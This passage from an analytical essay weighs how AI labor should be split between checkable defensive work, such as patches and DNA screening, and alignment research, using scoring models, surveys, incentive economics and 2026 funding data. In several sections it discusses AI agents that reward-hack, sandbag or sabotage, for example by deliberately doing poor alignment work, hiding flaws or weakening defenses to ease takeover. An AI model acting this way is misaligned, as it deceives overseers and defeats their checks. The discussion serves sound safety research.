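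| Model evaluation | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 28 (2nd) | 2,160 (1st) | 5 (1st) |
| Biosecurity | 6 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 22 (3rd) | 540 (4th) | 2 (5th) |
| Alignment research | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 21 (4th) | 600 (3rd) | 3 (tied 2nd) |
| Coordination | 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 18 (5th) | 288 (5th) | 3 (tied 2nd) |

Adding the scores puts cyber defense first, while multiplying them puts model evaluation first and swaps biosecurity and alignment research. Biosecurity drops to last when only the lowest score counts. Small disagreements about the scores matter as much as the choice of method. If cyber defense got a 4 for returns instead of a 3, its product would rise to 2,592, and it would also rank first under multiplication.

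Urgency makes little difference here because all five fields are urgent. Without it, cyber defense would tie with model evaluation, and biosecurity with alignment research. Since urgent work may need little AI labor, it is better to leave urgency out of the score and use it to work out the latest start date.

Multiplication is the best justified of the three methods, because the safety that AI labor adds equals the number of outputs people accept, times the share of them that are good, times the safety each good one adds. If any of these is zero, the labor adds no safety. Taking the minimum is better when a single limit determines the result. For example, if maintainers can review only 20 patches a month, it makes no difference whether agents write 200 or 2,000.

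But ratings from 1 to 10 are not real quantities. A field that scores 8 for checkability isn't necessarily twice as checkable as one that scores 4, and even the choice of scale can change the order. If the scale ran from 5 to 14 instead, every score would rise by four, and cyber defense would again have a higher product than model evaluation (14,196 to 14,040). Estimates of actual quantities, such as accepted patches per thousand dollars, avoid this problem.

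### What experts thought in 2025

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, also multiplied scores, but they asked different questions. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The experts rated only the areas they knew, using a scale from 1 to 5 for their agreement with two statements:

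1. Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
2. Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiply an area's two average ratings to get what they call its promise. They chose multiplication because they wanted a high-ranking area to do well on both questions. For example, restricting access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while measuring models' uncertainty scored 3.75 on both. Both pairs of ratings add up to 7.5, but their products are 13.06 and 14.06, which rank the areas 44th and 35th.

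Predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers followed at 20.22, and tests for deception and related behavior at 20.19. Several theories of how neural networks learn scored lowest. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore did well both here and among the safety areas in Wehner's model, although he didn't ask how important the areas were.

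The exact ranks mean very little because few experts rated each area. O'Brien and colleagues, who describe their results as directional, excluded 29 areas with too few ratings. Only three experts rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5. The experts were also rating their own specialties, which they may have favored.

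Averages can hide disagreement too. The experts largely agreed about monitoring AI agents, with a variance of about 0.5 on both questions. They disagreed much more about designing verifiable, robust AI systems, where the variances were 2.63 and 2.97. The highest possible variance on this scale is about 4, which occurs when half the experts answer 1 and half answer 5. A funder who saw only that area's moderate averages, 3.92 and 3.33, would miss that some experts thought it very promising and others hardly promising. A small trial may be worth more in such an area than in one where the experts all gave middling ratings.

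The survey comes closer to measuring marginal value than Wehner's model does, because its tractability question is about extra money. But it doesn't measure suitability for AI labor, and AI agents could do far less when the experts answered than they can now. If cheap AI labor raised the tractability of access control from 2.75 to 4.25, its promise would rise to 20.19, level with the tests for deception. Agents can now do much of the programming for access control, though organizations would still have to install the result.

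### Ranking tasks and dividing the labor

The differences between tasks within a field matter more than the field's overall score. A company that funded cyber defense first and biosecurity third could still waste labor on finding software flaws that maintainers have no time to fix, while putting too little labor into DNA screening.

The same is true within alignment research, which David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides into four kinds of task:

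1. Carrying out specified work, such as running a known set of tests on a new model.
2. Open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for flattery.
3. Turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it.
4. Judging which research directions are worth pursuing.

A single project may need all four kinds of task. Africa expects AI to automate specified work first because it is clear and easy to check, gives fast feedback, resembles plenty of training data and draws on few fields at once. In March 2026, he predicted that this automation would be nearly complete for most alignment work within 6 to 12 months. He expected AI to help people turn vague concerns into precise questions perhaps twice as fast, with no sudden improvement within 18 months. He admits that measurements of AI's ability at this third kind of task are limited.

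He concludes that funders should stop paying people mainly to carry out specified work and spend more on researchers with good judgment. This is consistent with ranking specified work first for AI, because the task that best suits AI labor can be the worst one to pay people to do. When AI makes experiments easy to run, one more experiment adds less value, and someone who can choose the right experiment adds more.

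The top-ranked task shouldn't necessarily get all the AI labor. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent-days to divide between two tasks, and L agent-days add 10√L points of safety on the first task and 5√L on the second. Giving all the labor to the first task adds about 316 points. Giving 800 agent-days to the first and 200 to the second adds about 354, and this is the best split because another agent-day would add the same amount to either task. The second task should therefore get a fifth of the labor, even though it adds only half as much safety as the first for any given amount of labor.

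Some tasks also make others more valuable. If an experiment makes people better at judging conceptual research, as Carlsmith hopes, its value includes the value of the conceptual work they can then accept. Scoring the two tasks separately would omit this added value and lead to too little labor being spent on the experiment.

The ratings also need regular updates. Africa tentatively expected AI to automate mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than experiments on AI models. When he wrote, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath was 37.5 percent, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of a revised version. This might justify rating alignment theory higher than Wehner did. But raising Wehner's insight rating for it from 1.5 to 6 would bring its overall score only to 4.83, still below interpretability, AI control and evaluations. Even if an AI system can prove difficult theorems, that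 doesn't give researchers a quick way to check whether they have chosen the right theory.

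## Why checkable defensive work may take AI labor first

Training, review, sales and management all favor work whose results people can check quickly. As a result, most of a company's safety labor could end up in checkable defensive work, such as patching software, improving DNA screening tools and monitoring agents, even if the company ranked alignment research first.

### Four causes

AI becomes better at whatever its developers can reward in training. A company can automatically score thousands of patches a day, but it can't score judgments about which alignment theory is sound. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study what happens when a score covers only some of the qualities that developers want. Suppose a research agent divides its effort between running experiments correctly, which a program can score, and interpreting them well, which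 it can't. If both matter equally and quality in each grows with the square root of effort, an ideal agent would split its effort evenly. An agent guided half by the score and half by what its developers want would put 80 percent into running experiments and 20 percent into interpreting them.

Wang and Huang prove that some neglect of this kind is unavoidable if effort is limited and the agent acts as if it were maximizing such a mixture. The proof concerns the balance between the two qualities, so a more capable model could still be better at both. They also expect the neglect to grow as agents use more tools, because testers have to check how the tools work together. If a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, testers have at least 19 things to check with 10 tools and at least 1,090 with 100. Testers who can check only one thing per tool would cover 53 percent of these with 10 tools and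 9 percent with 100.

Limited time for human review is another reason AI labor may go to checkable defensive work first. Suppose a reviewer works 40 hours a week and needs half an hour to check a patch but eight hours to check an alignment study. The reviewer can clear 80 patches or 5 studies a week, so a manager with idle agents will get far more finished work by assigning them to patches. Patches are the wrong choice if an accepted study adds more than 16 times as much safety as a patch, but the manager has to guess at the value of a study and may go by the number of finished patches instead. Patches also lose their advantage once the people who install them fall behind, as many software maintainers already have.

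Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. But they add that when a task is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, competition may push companies to use the AI's output unchecked. A shortage of reviewers could therefore lead a company either to neglect alignment research or to rely on alignment research that nobody has checked.

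Customers also influence where AI labor goes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users. A bank that buys better security suffers fewer break-ins, whereas research on aligning a model three generations ahead would benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing. Customers pay for some alignment work, since they don't want a model that lies to them or deletes their files, but they pay mostly to fix failures they can see.

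Finally, managers and funders like results they can measure. A security team can report that it fixed 500 flaws this quarter. A team doing conceptual alignment research may have spent the quarter learning that its most promising idea was wrong, which could be very valuable but looks like failure to the people who set its budget.

### What strong rewards do to unmeasured work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why rewarding measured work can backfire. Their best-known example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder on the basic skills that are tested but spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Critics of such schemes preferred a fixed salary, and the model shows when a fixed salary is better.

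In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The worker decides how to divide their attention, and attention to one task makes attention to the other more costly. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly, the best reward for an extra day on it is

reward = value of a day on the measured task − (value of a day on the unmeasured task × days displaced)

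Suppose a day of measured work is worth 10, a day of unmeasured work is worth 15, and each extra day of measured work displaces half a day of unmeasured work. The best reward for a day of measured work is then 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, far less than the work is worth. If each extra day displaces 0.8 of a day, the best reward is −2, so any bonus for measured work does more harm than good. If instead a day of measured work leads the worker to do 0.2 of a day more of unmeasured work, the best reward rises to 13.

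Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed payment with no bonus for speed. This holds only if the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

### Whether the result applies to AI labor

AI agents don't work for wages, so the result applies most directly to the people who direct them. Suppose a company judges a research manager by how many problems their agents solve. With a fixed compute budget, each agent-day the manager spends on patching leaves one fewer for alignment research. A manager who cares about alignment and assigns agents to it will lose bonuses or get a smaller budget next year.

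The result is weaker if success in defense brings in more compute, because alignment research might then get more labor than before, even with a smaller share of the total. It is also weaker where defensive work helps alignment research, for example by making it safer to run experiments on models that might try to escape.

The model also implies that employers should give the tasks easiest to measure to one worker and the hardest to another, so that strong rewards for the first worker can't draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. An AI company could set targets for its patching team and give its alignment team a fixed budget of AI labor without such targets.

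But someone still has to set the two budgets. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) studies a manager who only allocates a resource, and notes that dividing up the job does not solve the problem in that case. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) proposes choosing a manager who personally favors the harder-to-measure activity. The company can then strongly reward measured results and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the other activity. For AI labor, this would mean letting someone who cares unusually strongly about alignment decide how to divide it. Such a manager might devote much of the labor to a favorite theory that nobody can evaluate.

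### Where money and compute went in 2026

No published figures show whether AI labor is moving from alignment research to checkable defense. Showing this would require measuring the AI labor each received at two or more different times. The 2026 figures either measure money, staff or publications instead, or combine all safety work.

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, shows no obvious move away from AI safety in its grants. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants have also grown quickly but remain much smaller. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution's alignment research. But the AI total combines securing computer systems with aligning models, and much of the money pays people, so we can't tell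 from it how funders divide AI labor.

Other funders publish even less detail. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million in 2026. Its AI resilience work focuses on biological threats, cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By November 1, the foundation hadn't published a list of the resilience grants it was finalizing in June, so outsiders can't calculate how much went to each area. Nvidia has promised compute worth $250 million over five years for British research on the "safety and security" of AI agents, which again combines safety and security in one figure.

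The 13 funders in Manifund's table expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though that total counts some of the money twice. Anthropic alone spent more than five times as much on compute and infrastructure between July and September, by You's estimate. The companies' decisions therefore affect where AI labor goes much more than the foundations' decisions do.

The best figure from a company is still the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic spent on safety during one week in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12 percent figure published alongside it as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work, not safety's share of that work. If so, the 12 percent figure doesn't show how much of Anthropic's AI labor goes to safety. Neither figure separates monitoring and security from research on how to align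 later models. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators track such measurements, which could eventually show a trend if each kind of safety work were reported separately.

OpenAI's safety monitoring is one example of a fairly checkable defense that uses a lot of compute. Constantin reported a 20 percent compute overhead, but this doesn't show that the compute would otherwise have gone to alignment research.

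Less direct measures are weaker still. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* collected the titles of companies' publications, had a language model estimate the probability that each was about safety, and then counted each as either safety research or not. A short blog post therefore counts as much as a project that used thousands of chips, and unpublished work doesn't count at all. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A headcount may show that safety is understaffed, but it doesn't measure how much AI labor goes to safety, because one person can now direct anywhere from five agents to five thousand.

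### The case for letting defense go first

Good defenses could give alignment researchers more time. Todd argues in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that if attackers can quickly steal the best models, companies will have very little time to put safety measures in place. Protecting the models could keep them away from reckless groups while research continues.

Moving AI labor to defense is worthwhile if the defenses delay the danger by more than the move delays alignment research. Suppose alignment research would take 30 months with all of a company's AI labor, and the company moves a quarter of that labor to defense. If the research can all be done in parallel, it now takes 40 months, so the defenses have to delay the danger by more than 10 months. If half of those 30 months consists of serial steps that extra labor can't shorten, the research takes only 35 months, and a delay of just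 over 5 months is enough. Moving AI labor to defense therefore causes the least delay in the parts of alignment research that are hardest to divide.

AI labor in defense can also free people for harder work. The economic principle of comparative advantage explains why this may be the best arrangement even when AI is better than people at everything. Suppose AI systems and people can produce these amounts in a day:

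| Worker | Units of defense | Units of alignment | Defense given up for one unit of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| One person | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The AI system is twice as productive as a person in alignment and a hundred times as productive in defense. If a person moves from defense to alignment for a day, the world loses 2 units of defense and gains 1 of alignment. The AI system can then move half a day from alignment to defense, producing 100 more units of defense. The amount of alignment research stays the same and defense rises by 98 units. People should therefore do the alignment research.

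### When people can't do enough alignment research

Comparative advantage shows who should move to alignment research first, but not how much alignment research is needed. Suppose there are 10 people and 100 AI systems, and making the next model safe takes 50 units of alignment research a day. If all the people do alignment and all the AI systems do defense, they produce 20,000 units of defense but only 10 of alignment. To reach 50, 20 of the AI systems have to switch to alignment. Defense then falls to 16,000 units, which is a small loss if the model would be dangerous with less than 50 units of alignment.

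The example also assumes that people can use the AI systems' alignment research without checking it. Suppose instead that a person needs a quarter of a day to check each unit. If all 10 people spend all their time checking, they can accept 40 units a day, four times what they could produce themselves. They would still be 10 units short, and more AI systems wouldn't help because nobody would have time to check the extra research. If checking a unit took longer than a day, people would get more done by doing the research themselves.

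People also can't switch between fields as easily as the example implies, since a good security engineer may be a poor alignment researcher. Catalini and colleagues add that people become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs reduces the number of people who will later be able to judge difficult work. This is a serious problem if the transition to advanced AI takes ten years, but much less so if it takes one.

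Not all alignment research needs rare human insight. Todd thinks engineering and operations are rapidly becoming its main bottleneck, and these are closer to what AI already does well. If a company reserved alignment research for people, they would spend time on work that agents could do.

### How defense first could go wrong

Defenses that hold against today's attackers may fail against far more capable AI. Such an AI might find flaws that today's agents missed, or persuade an employee to let it in. It might not need to break in if it already had access to the company's computers. Some protections, such as respirators and mathematical proofs about software, should last longer, but each covers only certain dangers.

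Delay is also riskier in alignment than in most fields. Todd calls losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI "a mistake that can only be made once". He thinks people need to be confident their AI systems are aligned before those systems start to speed up AI research, because the same systems will build and align the next generation. A company that spent the last year before that point patching software could have very secure computers but no good way to tell whether its new model was trustworthy. Nobody knows how long alignment research will take, so the company couldn't count on catching up later.

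The harm from shifting AI labor to defense depends on what that labor could have achieved in alignment. If reviewers are already overwhelmed and nobody has a good experiment to run, the shift does little harm. If agents could be running useful alignment experiments but their managers keep them on patches because patches are easier to count, the shift is a mistake. The company would have trouble noticing this mistake because every report would show rising output.

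### Whether AI help is easier to trust outside alignment

Another argument for starting with defense is that people may have less reason to fear sabotage there. Wiblin made this point when he suggested to Cotra, in her interview with 80,000 Hours, that alignment might be the worst use of AI labor. She replied that a misaligned AI would also have reason to weaken defenses, because strong defenses would make takeover harder.

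Wiblin then described two groups of people. Those who think alignment is extremely hard would assume that any solution an AI proposed was sabotage, so they would see the plan as self-defeating. Those who think alignment is fairly easy expect to have a brilliant AI they can trust, and they want to use it for everything else. Cotra agreed that every use of AI becomes easier for the second group. But she said the usual plan starts with people unsure whether the AI is aligned, so they have to find ways to rely on its work before they know. She is fairly optimistic that they can get useful work from early systems this way.

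Cotra is right about motive, but a saboteur also needs an opportunity. Tests are likely to expose an agent that submits a fake patch, whereas an agent that slants a theoretical argument may never be caught. This supports Wiblin's intuition for checkable tasks, but not for defense as a whole. An agent could find a serious flaw in a power grid's software and not report it, or write a pandemic plan with a subtle weakness. Some alignment tasks, such as reproducing an experiment, are easier to check than either of these defensive tasks.

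Cotra also described a case in which misaligned systems help with AI research but deliberately do poor work on alignment and biodefense. A company that assigned AI labor to the fields where it got the best results would then move it away from alignment, as the systems intended. Poor results from agents are therefore weak evidence that a field doesn't suit AI labor, unless people have checked that the agents were trying.

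### Reserving a share of AI labor

Companies could prevent some of the shift by setting labor aside in advance. Gan says the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Wiblin imagined a contract in which competing companies each committed half their compute to safety, so that none lost its relative position. Cotra thought this would probably conflict with antitrust law, though Wiblin suggested governments might make an exception.

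She also doubted that a law could easily enforce such a share. Auditors would have to ask every team what it was working on and judge whether that counted as safety, which would take regulators with much deeper technical knowledge than governments have now. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log the chip-hours each task uses and details such as the model and data involved. They think companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic method, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, the error could be as large as the company's entire safety budget when that budget is small.

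Researchers also disagree about timing. Cotra would raise safety's share as AI gets better at the work. In Gan's model, it is better to shift compute from customers to safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. If development at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, this approach lowers it to 14 percent. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the research also makes AI more capable. Much alignment research does, because a model that follows instructions better is also more useful to customers.

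None of these rules would stop safety work from shifting toward tasks that are easy to check. A company required to devote 20 percent of its AI labor to safety could meet the target entirely with patches and monitoring. To prevent this, it would need to reserve some of that labor for research that is hard to measure, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model puts easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. The reserve should also cover work on better ways to check that research, because otherwise the agents might use it to produce papers that nobody can use.

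### Making alignment research easier to check

In the example with 10 people and 100 AI systems, people could accept only 40 units of alignment research a day because each unit took a quarter of a day to check. If a better method cut this to a fifth of a day, they could accept the 50 units they needed. Adding more agents to do the research would not raise the limit, but agents could help develop the checking method.

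But faster checking helps only if it remains accurate. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have warned that even honest automated research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe. In Wang and Huang's model of a related problem, scoring one more quality still leaves agents with a reason to neglect the unscored ones. They propose calculating in advance which qualities a scoring system undervalues, so that developers can correct it before using the agent. Developers would first have to list the qualities that matter, but in alignment research, nobody may have thought of the one that is most dangerous to leave out.

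### Funding research that AI can do

Funders could instead choose alignment research that already suits AI, such as the mathematical research Cotra has suggested. She would also like foundations to track their spending on AI labor separately and check regularly whether its share is growing as fast as AI's abilities. This would help them notice when a field was ready for much more AI labor, even if AI was still bad at the foundation's own work. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after its first conversation about the idea. The grant pays for people's work, but the mathematicians could later give AI agents well-defined problems to solve.

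An obvious objection is that this favors easy work over important work. Suppose a dollar of human labor buys equal amounts of mathematical and conceptual research, while a dollar of AI labor buys 20 times as much mathematical research but only twice as much conceptual research. AI labor then buys ten times as much mathematical research as conceptual research per dollar, so shifting money to mathematics makes sense if a unit of it adds more than a tenth as much safety as a unit of conceptual research. That is a low bar for theorems about the right problem. But theorems about an idealized system unlike any real model might add nothing, however cheap they were, so a funder should pay people to work out which theorems would matter before paying for agents to prove them.
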